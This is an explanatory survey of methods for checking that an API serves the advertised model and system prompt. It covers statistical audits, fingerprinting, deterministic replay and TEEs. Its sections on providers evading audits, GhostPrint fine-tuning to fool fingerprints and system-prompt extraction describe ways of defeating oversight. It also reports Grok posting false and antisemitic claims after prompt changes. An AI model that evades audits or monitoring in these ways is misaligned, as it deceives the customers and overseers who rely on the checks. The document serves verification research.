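1. Score each answer. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. At each position, the auditor subtracts the average surprisal that the model's own choices would have there. Adding up these differences over the answer gives S, and adding up the variances gives V. The score is z = S/√V, the answer's excess surprisal in standard deviations.

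2. Align the temperature. A provider with a higher temperature produces more surprising text throughout. The auditor recalculates the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which they add up to nearly zero.

3. Count the answers that still score above 3.

4. Compare the count with a threshold. Beforehand, the auditor generates answers locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulates many honest audits of each. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time. The threshold is the largest of these counts, and the endpoint fails if its own count is higher.

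To see what a score of 3 means, suppose the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10% at each of ten positions. An answer that uses the unlikely token once is typical and scores 0. An answer that uses it three times scores about 2.1, and one that uses it four times scores about 3.2 and counts as atypical.

Mei and colleagues tried this on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. To measure false alarms, they used real answers from 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, 17 for Qwen and 9 for Gemma. To measure power, they mixed answers from a cheaper or older model into answers from the named one. They used short answers with fixed settings and longer ones with the provider's default settings. The table shows the results when 10% of the answers came from the main substitute, which was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, for Qwen and the cheaper Gemma-4-26B-A4B for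 Gemma.

| Named model and request type | Largest false-alarm rate (200 requests) | Atypical answers allowed in 200 | Power, 200 requests | Power, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, fixed settings, up to 30 tokens | 0.035 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default settings, up to 400 tokens | 0.002 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, fixed settings, up to 30 tokens | 0.003 | 8 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
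| Gemma-4-31B-it, default settings, up to 400 tokens | 0.069 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. When Mei and colleagues set thresholds for the MMD and rank tests that allowed for the same legitimate configurations, both tests had zero power on the short answers. If the list of legitimate configurations had left out repetition and presence penalties, the audit would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time on short answers.

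The false-alarm figures are reliable only if all 26 endpoints served the advertised models. Mei and colleagues judged this from provider metadata, documentation and a short test of whether each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting. If some of these providers answered a small share of requests with a different model, the figures would not reveal it.

The method also failed against one substitute. When Qwen3.6-27B came from its developer's own platform with default settings, power was 0.00 at a 10% swap rate and 0.07 at 25%, and increasing the number of requests to 400 didn't help. When the same model came from another provider, power was 0.69 and 0.98 at those rates. The chance of detecting a substitute therefore depends on both the model and how it is served, which an auditor cannot know in advance. A dishonest provider could look for settings that make its substitute harder to detect.

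One endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of the audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. So the audit can detect an undisclosed prompt, but an auditor who tests an agent with a disclosed prompt has to include that prompt when scoring, or the audit will flag an honest operator.

### Rare swaps

Any audit by sampling has trouble catching a provider that rarely substitutes another model. If 1% of answers come from a substitute, a sample of 200 contains two of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.99^200, or about 0.13. Two are too few to trigger API-TAIL, which requires at least six atypical answers. Even if every substituted answer scored above 3 and no honest answer did, the sample would contain six or more substituted answers less than 2% of the time.

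Sending more requests raises the chance of seeing a swapped answer, but the cost rises in proportion. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, an auditor needs about 300 requests at a 1% swap rate and about 3,000 at 0.1%. The auditor may still not recognise a swapped answer, because a good substitute writes mostly ordinary text.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, an audit with a number of requests planned in advance. The auditor asks the endpoint for random digits or strings, because each model has its own biases when it tries to be random. A calibration step measures how often the named model and the suspected substitute each give answers that are unusual for the named model. The auditor can then detect a swap and estimate the fraction of requests the substitute answers. Suppose 2% of the named model's answers are unusual, 50% of the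 substitute's are, and the endpoint's rate is 14%. The estimated fraction is (0.14 − 0.02)/(0.50 − 0.02), or 25%. On commercial models that were different enough to tell apart, IRIS caught a 30% swap with an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.017. For rare swaps, the number of requests needed is roughly inversely proportional to the swapped fraction.

A passed audit puts an upper limit on how often a provider substitutes another model, but it does not show that any particular answer came from the named model. That limit may be enough for a customer who buys a million answers and worries about average quality. Someone about to make a single large deal with an agent cares about the few messages in that deal, and those could come from a different model.

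### Closed weights and drift

All of these audits compare the endpoint with a trusted source of the same model. For an open-weight model, that can be a copy on the auditor's machine. If the developer keeps the weights secret, the only source is the developer's endpoint, and an outsider can only compare that endpoint with its earlier outputs.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap method for detecting changes to the model behind an endpoint. The method sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate between identical requests, so it averages each token's value over a number of requests and compares the averages from two periods with a permutation test. In trials on deliberately altered open models, it could detect a single step of additional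 training. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test, which was also less accurate on such small changes.

A study of 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. When asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The study found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025. The following spring, Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 system fingerprints for that model name. Although the periods differ, the two results suggest that a fingerprint can change without a noticeable change in the model's output.

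*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only text output, because only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick its most likely token, but for some inputs the top two candidates are almost exactly tied, and tiny numerical differences decide which one comes out. The researchers find these border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping the ones that get more than one answer. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the endpoint then gives the same answer every time.

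A single border input is weak evidence, because two exactly tied tokens give three identical answers a quarter of the time by chance. With five such inputs, the chance that all of them do so is about one in a thousand. Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, using five border inputs where they had found that many, and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They found eight. One matched Together AI's public changelog, which lists a 29 January redirect of requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a 14B model. The method needs a border input, and the researchers could find one for only 78% of a set of 131 endpoints.

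Monitoring of this kind would help catch honest mistakes. Chauvin and colleagues recount that in 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, and that at the peak the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. But a drift test can't identify whether the weights, the system prompt or the chip changed. It also can't show that the endpoint served the named model to begin with, because an endpoint that has served a cheaper model since its first day would show no drift.

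### What audits of resellers have found

When a company resells a closed model, the developer's own API can serve as the trusted reference. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used it to examine "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developer does not. They identified 17 of these services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They then audited 24 endpoints from three of the most popular services.

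The researchers mainly used LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of crafted questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the model advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a controlled trial with six endpoints whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap reported a substitution 3% of the time when there was none. It missed 5% of actual substitutions, while the MMD test missed 19%.

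These results are strong evidence that some resellers do not deliver what they sell, but the 45.83% mismatch rate is not a fraud rate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that a match supports a conclusion about the model but does not prove it. Two of the 11 mismatches pointed to a more expensive relative of the advertised model (GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini), and saving money is an unlikely reason for those substitutions. The audited services were also not a random sample.

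A fingerprint match was equally weak evidence that an endpoint served the claimed model. All three resellers' Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints passed the LLMmap check, but they answered only about 37% of questions correctly on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, while Google's own API reached 83.8%. The researchers could not determine the cause. LLMmap's fingerprints are designed to tolerate small variations in a model, and evidently they can also match despite a large loss of ability.

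Benchmarks alone would have missed other cases. LLMmap matched one reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" to Qwen2.5-7B. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.9% on the science questions of GPQA, against 44.6% for the real GPT-4o-mini. The gap was clear only on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%.

### Providers that recognise an audit

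The most serious objection to all these methods is that a dishonest provider can detect likely tests and serve the claimed model only then. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could compare incoming prompts with known benchmarks and identity questions, send any matches to the real model, and send the rest to a cheaper one. They also describe how it could substitute the cheaper model less often when traffic begins to look like a test. Many audits are easy to spot. The MMD test repeats the same prompts, IRIS asks for strings of random digits, and log probability tracking sends the letter "x" every hour.

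An auditor can make the audit look like normal use. The rank test and API-TAIL both need only one answer to each prompt, and the prompts can be ordinary questions. Many of the prompts in both sets of experiments came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, but a provider could download WildChat and check incoming prompts against it. A careful auditor would write new prompts, or score the answers to requests it had made for its own purposes. The second option leaves no separate audit traffic for the provider to recognise. API-TAIL can do this because it works on text that has already been returned, provided the auditor has the complete input behind each answer.

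Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues argue instead that providers have an incentive not to store or fake answers for monitoring requests. Doing so risks creating inconsistencies elsewhere, and if customers found out, it would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This argument is more persuasive for a large company than for the resellers above. Individuals who give no verifiable identity run 15 of the 17, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time Zhang, Jiang and colleagues published.

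Providers can also defeat a test by withholding the information it needs. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token requests used for tracking there, though not on its own API. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this to prevent tracking. A provider can also train the substitute to imitate the original. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite GhostPrint, a 2026 attack that fine-tunes a weaker model until it passes fingerprinting audits, so the provider does not need to recognise the auditor.

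Audits that use natural prompts can also miss a swap. Zhu and colleagues let the swap rate depend on the prompt, but acknowledge that they have not tested their method against a provider that knows how it works. Suppose a provider swaps the model only when two agents are negotiating a payment. An audit made up of general questions would find nothing, however many it included, because the endpoint runs the named model on those prompts. The auditor has to include the kind of exchange that the other party will rely on, and keep the provider from distinguishing test prompts from real ones. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method available to users reliably catches a determined provider, and they look to trusted hardware instead, which the provider would have to agree to install.

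## Re-running the computation with the claimed weights

A statistical audit evaluates a provider using many answers and can't verify any single one. A verifier who has the named model's weights and the full input behind an answer can check that answer directly by re-running the computation. An honest provider running the right model would often fail a test that required the second run to produce exactly the same text.

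### Why the same input can give different answers

A language model computes its answers mostly by adding up long lists of numbers. The computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101.

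A GPU speeds up a long sum by splitting it into blocks, adding up each block separately and combining the totals. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the split can depend on the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. The same prompt can therefore go through different additions at busy and quiet times. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified this varying load as the main reason that hosted models answer identical requests differently.

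The rounding differences are tiny, but they can decide a near-tie between two tokens, as with the border inputs used to detect model changes, and every later token can then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a Thinking Machines experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 runs with random sampling switched off. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the load on a server running SGLang, a popular serving program, altered its answers to 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

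The results can also differ because the server generates an answer one token at a time, while a verifier usually feeds the finished text through the model in a single pass, which is faster. The two methods are mathematically equivalent but group the additions differently.

### What deterministic serving achieves and costs

Thinking Machines rewrote the main GPU routines so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch, and Qwen3-8B then gave identical output in 1,000 runs. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%, and SGLang's developers later cut the loss to about 34%. The slowdown also affects other users. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output forced its whole batch onto the slower routines and reduced throughput by 56%.

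Newer designs add less overhead. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape, because most ordinary routines give a token the same result at any position in a batch of the same shape. Xin and colleagues keep the fast routines but fix in advance the settings that the software would otherwise choose based on the batch. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM.

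Those built-in modes do not always work for a verifier. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, ran each of them with two attention routines. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations gave identical results in every test, but on Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches in every category of test. One category compared the numbers a model computes while writing an answer with those it computes when reading the finished answer, which is the comparison a verifier makes. In that category, the best combination on Gemma matched at 192 of 384 positions, and the other three matched at no more than five.

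Qin and colleagues built an engine called Vosti that fixes its routines in advance, and they proved with verification software that its scheduling and caching do not affect the results. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Vosti writes long answers faster than vLLM's deterministic modes, but it is slower than normal serving. The guarantee assumes that both sides use the same platform, so a verifier with a different kind of GPU still has to tolerate small differences.

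### Comparing fingerprints of internal activations

A verifier can allow for such differences by comparing activations, the numbers computed inside the model, instead of the text. Activations shift slightly between honest runs but change a lot if the model is different. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the activations of the last hidden layer, a list of several thousand numbers from which the model computes the next token.

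1. Once every 32 tokens, the server takes the 128 largest numbers in that list and notes their positions. Rounding errors affect large numbers less than small ones.
2. It encodes the positions and values as a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and sends the coefficients, which take up 258 bytes.
3. The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through its own copy of the model in one pass and finds its own 128 largest numbers.
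4. It compares each of them with the value the polynomial gives for that position.

A computer stores such a number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. For the common 16-bit format bf16, the check passes if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and, where the exponents agree, the mantissas differ by a mean of at most 10 and a median of at most 8.

Honest runs on different GPUs and with different attention routines produced at most 28 exponent mismatches, while a wrong model produced at least 125. The check also detected the use of bf16 in place of the claimed, more precise 32-bit format. Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no misses in these experiments. But the margin was small for 8-bit arithmetic, which they expect to detect reliably only if the server and verifier use the same hardware and attention routine.

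Prime Intellect used TOPLOC to check untrusted machines in a distributed training project. According to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the answers. The validators could also check only a random sample, since an operator who doesn't know which answers will be checked has a reason to be honest on all of them.

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a check that doesn't require the user to run the model. A platform that connects users with computing providers trains two small networks on the named model's activations. The provider runs the first network on its activations and returns the result, a vector of about 4 KB. The user runs the second network on that vector to predict a fact about the prompt, such as which words it contains, and compares the prediction with the prompt. The prediction should be right only if the activations came from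 the named model.

In the basic version, a provider could search for a vector that satisfied the second network without running any language model, and this attack succeeded 99.9% of the time. SVIP therefore adds a secret that the provider doesn't know. With five models of 13 to 70 billion parameters, the check wrongly rejected 3.49% of honest queries on average and accepted less than 3% of queries answered by smaller models. The check took less than 0.01 seconds per query.

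A platform can combine many queries into one verdict by setting a minimum pass rate. Sun and colleagues calculate that if both error rates are below 5%, 30 independent queries reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to below 0.001%. The calculation assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on every query. With the reported error rates, a provider that swaps the model on 20% of queries would pass about 78% of the checks, which exceeds a minimum pass rate of 50%. Detecting this would require a higher minimum and more queries.

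Activation fingerprints have a more basic weakness, which Karvonen and colleagues point out. A fingerprint can show that the named model could have processed a text, but not that the model generated it. A provider could write anything, run the named model over it and return a perfect fingerprint. A customer who fears a cheap substitute is still fairly well protected, because the provider has to run the expensive model anyway, although processing a text takes less compute than generating it. The gap is serious for someone dealing with an agent, because an operator who controls the server could change "cooperate" to "defect" in the model's answer and fingerprint the altered message. SVIP's vector describes only how the model processed the prompt, so it is even weaker evidence about the answer.

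### Replaying the random choices

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words as well. It relies on the way serving programs such as vLLM pick tokens. For each possible next token i, the model produces a raw score ℓᵢ, called a logit. The server adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

The noise comes from a random number generator started from a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the noise. The server sends only the text. The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through its own copy of the model once, adds the same noise at each position, and finds the token with the highest total, which is the one it would have picked. The score at that position is this highest total minus the total for the token the server returned, capped at a maximum.

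Suppose the logits for "yes" and "no" are 5.0 and 4.8, the noise terms are 0.1 and 0.9, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 5.1 and 5.7, so an honest server should return "no", which scores 0. If it returns "yes", the score is 0.6, the difference between the totals.

More than 98% of tokens match exactly between honest runs. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on trusted runs. The table shows how well the averages separated honest from altered servers for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. Each figure is an AUC, the probability that an altered server's batch of tokens scores higher than an honest server's, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

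| Change to the server | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.9776 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Stored attention data (the KV cache) rounded to 8 bits | 0.8317 | 0.9786 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5284 | 0.6235 | 0.7688 |

The small temperature change was hard to detect because the honest runs came from several hardware setups, which increased normal variation. When the verifier used the same setup as the server, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Deciding how much variation to count as honest is partly a matter of judgement. For this model, Karvonen and colleagues left runs from the Hugging Face software library out of the main baseline because they differed from vLLM runs about as much as runs with the KV cache rounded to 8 bits did.

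Token-DiFR is also hard to evade by adjusting settings. It still detected a rounded model when the provider tuned the temperature to match the expected average likelihood. A simpler check, which only measures how likely the answer is under the named model, failed under the same tuning.

Their other method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and needs far fewer tokens. It detected 4-bit rounding with an AUC of 0.9997 using two tokens. It sends 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC but, like TOPLOC, can't show who chose the words. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both of their methods when the stakes are high.

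Token-DiFR's averages may not be enough to verify a single important message, since they apply to a batch of text rather than to each answer in it. A forced change to one decisive word could still stand out. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B on matching hardware, about 99.9% of honest tokens scored 0.12 or less, and a word that was very unlikely under the model would score much higher. Karvonen and colleagues tested random errors in 1% of tokens, not a deliberate change to one word.

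An operator who can choose the seed could generate many answers and disclose the seed that produced the one it prefers. That answer would pass the check because the model did produce it. The other party should therefore supply the seed after the operator has committed to the rest of the input.

Most providers of closed models would have to change their service to allow this, because the verifier needs the weights, the seed and the exact procedure for picking tokens. For open-weight models, a customer can do without the seed by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the sampling noise. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public Llama 3.1 8B services this way, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores were close to those of the full 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of an 8-bit version, consistent with what each advertised. The other three had higher scores.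 A dishonest provider could defeat this test by running the right model only when the temperature is zero.

### Settling disputes between replicas

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that needs no tolerance. A client gives the same task to two or more providers and accepts the result if they all agree. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power, who may be the client, finds the first point where their computations differ.

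1. Each provider sends hashes of its intermediate states at regular intervals. The referee finds the first hash that differs, and the providers rerun that stretch and send more closely spaced hashes. With 20 intervals in each round, three rounds can pick out one step among 8,000.
2. The providers then send a hash for each operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
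3. If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks at the model's published structure. If they disagree about the operation's inputs, it checks them against the hashes of earlier states. If they agree on the inputs but not the output, it recomputes that one operation.

Recomputing one operation takes roughly a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model. Arun and colleagues designed the protocol mainly for training but say it extends directly to inference. In principle it catches every substitution, however slight, because different weights, coarser rounding or an extra word in the prompt would change the hash.

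The method guarantees the correct result if at least one provider is honest. It requires honest providers to get exactly the same numbers, so Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order. RepOps made Llama 8B inference take 98% longer on an 80 GB A100 GPU, and it works only with 32-bit numbers on a single GPU. With two providers running the task, the client pays for roughly four times the normal computation.

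Sun and colleagues reject the simpler idea of comparing two providers' answers, partly because one company may control both. RepOps removes their objection that honest providers can disagree, but two colluding providers could still return the same false result, so no dispute would start. The method also doesn't suit a closed model that only one company can run.

### Sparing the verifier a GPU

Except for SVIP, the activation and token checks above require the verifier to run the whole model, which takes expensive hardware if the model is large. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) has the server do the extra work instead. As it answers, the server commits to the activations in every layer. The verifier then chooses layers and positions to inspect, and the server reveals the values there with short proofs that they belong to the committed data. The verifier can check those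 proofs without a GPU. For LLaMA 2, the scheme added 0.97% to the server's inference time, and verification took 0.12% of the time needed to run the model.

The proofs show that the server has not changed a value since committing to it, but not that the value came from the named model. Baser and colleagues state that only the commitment checks have a negligible chance of error, while the chance of accepting a wrong answer depends statistically on which points the verifier inspects. The scheme also needs a trusted party to generate its public parameters from secret numbers, because anyone who knew those numbers could forge proofs.

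*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the server's main processor. The TEE sends the attention calculations, a large part of the model's work, to an ordinary GPU and checks the results. Earlier systems of this kind check matrix multiplications with Freivalds' algorithm. If the GPU returns C as the product of A and B, the TEE picks a random vector r and tests whether A(Br) equals Cr. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, this takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. If C is wrong, a random vector of zeros and ones reveals the error at least half the time, so 20 tests would miss it less than once in a million. Chen and colleagues devised new checks for attention because its results include rounding errors and exponentials as well as products.

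In tests on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, VeriAttn produced the first token for a 6,000-token prompt 2.6 to 3.4 times faster than the earlier way of dividing work between TEE and GPU, and 3.1 to 5.2 times faster than running everything in the TEE. It was about a hundred times faster than zkLLM, which produces a zero-knowledge proof. The client has to trust the maker of the TEE, but the checker works with any GPU. VeriAttn covers only attention and would leave the model's other layers to the earlier technique.

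### When the weights are secret

Most of these methods assume that the verifier, or a platform it trusts, has the weights. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a customer of a closed model never has the weights, the full input, or the seed, so neither fingerprints nor replayed tokens will work. The developer could run the check itself, but then the customer would again be relying on the developer's word.

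*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that runs in a TEE on the provider's premises, so the provider keeps the weights. The provider first publishes a hash of the model. It runs the model on ordinary GPUs, with the layers divided into blocks, saves the activations that pass between blocks, and sends the client their hashes. Later, the client picks some blocks at random. The TEE loads those blocks, confirms that the saved data match the hashes, recomputes the blocks and checks that the results agree within a small tolerance. The client learns only the result of the check. Because the TEE loads one block at a time, it does not need enough memory for the whole model.

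The chance of catching a provider depends on how much of the model it changed. If it replaces the whole model, every block should fail, so checking one is enough. If it tampers with one block out of 20, an audit of two blocks has a 10% chance of catching it. Over 20 such audits of answers with the same tampering, the chance of catching it at least once is about 88%. The provider must send the hashes before it knows which blocks the client will choose. Jin and colleagues also assume that the published hash is trustworthy and that nobody can break into the TEE. The hash commits the provider to one set of weights, but someone still has to verify that those weights belong to the advertised model.

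### What the verifier must know about the prompt

To repeat a computation, the verifier needs the model's full input, including the system prompt, the chat template, earlier messages and any documents or tool results. As with API-TAIL, an honest server will fail the check if the verifier leaves out the system prompt.

Ong and colleagues secretly added system prompts to the input and had the verifier replay the answers without them. Even a few words telling the model always to praise tacos produced at least 67 exponent mismatches out of 128, and a longer prompt advertising vitamins produced at least 95, both well above the limit of 38. The researchers warn that small changes to an existing prompt are much harder to detect.

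If the operator discloses the prompt, the check tests it together with the weights. A pass is evidence that this model, with this prompt and template, produced the answer, but a verifier can't tell from a failure alone which part was wrong. When Karvonen and colleagues tested public Llama services, Cerebras and DeepInfra were among the three with higher scores, and both turned out to use an older chat template with an older system prompt. The researchers think this probably explains much of the difference, but they did not test it separately. A verifier who suspects a particular prompt could replay the answers with it and see whether the scores fall.

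Audits that use Jin and colleagues' method should always include the first block. If a provider adds a hidden prompt but otherwise runs the model honestly, the saved activations will be consistent from one block to the next, and the only mismatch will be between the client's input and the first block. A client who picks blocks at random could easily miss it.

An agent's operator may have good reasons not to reveal the whole input, which might include its negotiating limits or other people's data. The operator could instead have a third party that both sides trust run the check on the full input. But a successful replay doesn't show that the input was genuine. If an operator gave the named model a forged document under the published prompt, the answer would still pass the check.

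## Comparing a published system prompt with the one in use

A verifier can test a system prompt by re-running an answer only if they have the whole prompt, so the completeness of published prompts matters as well as their accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies' own chatbots, where one company is both operator and provider. Outsiders have been comparing the published text with these products since at least 2025.

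### What companies publish

Anthropic has published prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that reviews AI companies' safety practices. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model and uses that version in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with search turned on, use unpublished versions. Updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, which other firms use to build agents. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, adds that Anthropic publishes no prompts for its agent products Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

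The published texts also leave out the tool descriptions. A model that can search the web or edit files receives a written description of each tool, often with instructions on when to use it, and this text shapes its answers just as the rest of the prompt does. When Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, asked Claude to list its tools, it named 23, and Anthropic had not published descriptions of any of them. Tool definitions were the biggest component of a captured 16,739-word Claude prompt that Breunig (2025) examined in *Claude's System Prompt*.

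In November 2026, 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) reported that a hacker had posted 953,659 characters of instructions on the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. About 330,000 of those characters described 128 tools, and another 428,000 were manuals for 44 tasks such as booking a restaurant by phone. The model's published prompt has 31,881 characters, so 凤凰网 concludes that Anthropic published less than 3.4% of the text. But the hacker reportedly took the leaked text from Claude Code, while the published prompt is for the chat apps, so the percentage probably compares prompts from two different products.

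Some of the text also varies between users and sessions. The published Fable 5.1 prompt has a placeholder for the current date. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from its published prompt, the model's output said that the core prompt is followed by blocks on memory, past chats, web search and other features, depending on what the user has enabled. To let others check an agent, an operator therefore has to publish the template and the rules for filling it in, or provide the completed text for each conversation.

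xAI publishes prompts in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. xAI describes them as prompts for its Grok chat assistant and the Grok bot on X. The Future of Life Institute also found text there that xAI inserts ahead of requests to Grok models through its API. An operator who rents Grok and honestly publishes its own prompt would leave this text out, but a reader can look it up. In the same review, which dates from late 2025, the institute found no transparency about system prompts for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

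The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI may give regulators access to more system prompts. Under Measure 7.1 of this voluntary code, model developers that sign it write a Model Report specifying how they intend the model to operate, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank competing instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* explains that companies submit this material to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. A person dealing with an agent would not normally see it. The measure does not apply to the many firms that build agents on other companies' models, and it does not itself provide a way to check that the submitted prompt is the one in use.

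### The Grok incidents

In May 2025, an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt led the chatbot to bring up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. xAI reversed the change, began publishing its prompts and promised to keep them up to date. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) regret that xAI never released the altered prompt, which they had wanted to test.

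Two months later, Grok began posting antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed a prompt that included a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line appears nowhere in the repository's history. Either xAI changed the prompt without updating the repository, or the line belonged to a part of the prompt that the repository did not cover. xAI was updating the repository by hand at the time, so either mistake would have been easy to make. Anyone who relied on the published text during the incident would have had the wrong prompt.

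xAI identified the line itself, so this is stronger evidence of a mismatch than any leak. It also shows that a published prompt can be wrong without anyone intending to deceive. Chan observes that xAI's risk management framework of 20 August 2025 still described no measures against unauthorised prompt changes, and suggests that developers plan for hardware-signed reports that would let outsiders match the two texts.

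Other Grok prompts became public that August without xAI releasing them. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2026), an audit of 88 commercial products' prompts, reports that exposed persona prompts told the model to act as a "crazy conspiracist". The Future of Life Institute's later list of the repository's contents does not mention persona prompts.

### Asking the model for its prompt

The obvious check is to ask the model what its prompt is. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated this with a program that questions a model repeatedly and in different ways. The researchers ran it on 41 models through OpenRouter and counted all of them as successes, meaning that each model's accounts of its prompt agreed with one another, with an average similarity of at least 0.7. The similarity score compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and reaches 1 when two embeddings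 point in the same direction. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that consistent answers are not necessarily accurate.

They could measure accuracy only where they had the true text.

| What the model recited | Similarity to the true prompt |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, compared with xAI's published prompt | 0.89 |
| Gemini CLI, compared with its public source code | 0.87 |
| Codex CLI, compared with its public source code | 0.67 |
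| Four models given test prompts, average | 0.72 |
| The same four, told not to reveal the prompt | 0.68 |
| The same four, warned in detail about extraction methods | 0.59 |

These scores are high when the gist is right. Changing "cooperate" to "defect" in one line of a long prompt would hardly lower the similarity, although that one word may be all that matters to a counterparty. Of the 41 models, only Grok returned actual prompt text with its markup. For 68% of the models, the program recovered only a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful and harmless.

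Some of what the models recited was clearly false. Eleven of the 41 named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and six never gave the right one despite repeated attempts. Some models may also have had no prompt to recite. The study reached Claude Opus 4.5 through an API, where Anthropic's published app prompts do not apply, yet the model described its instructions consistently, with a score of 0.874. OpenRouter or a company behind it may have added a prompt, or the model may have been describing habits it acquired in training, which would be just as consistent across answers.

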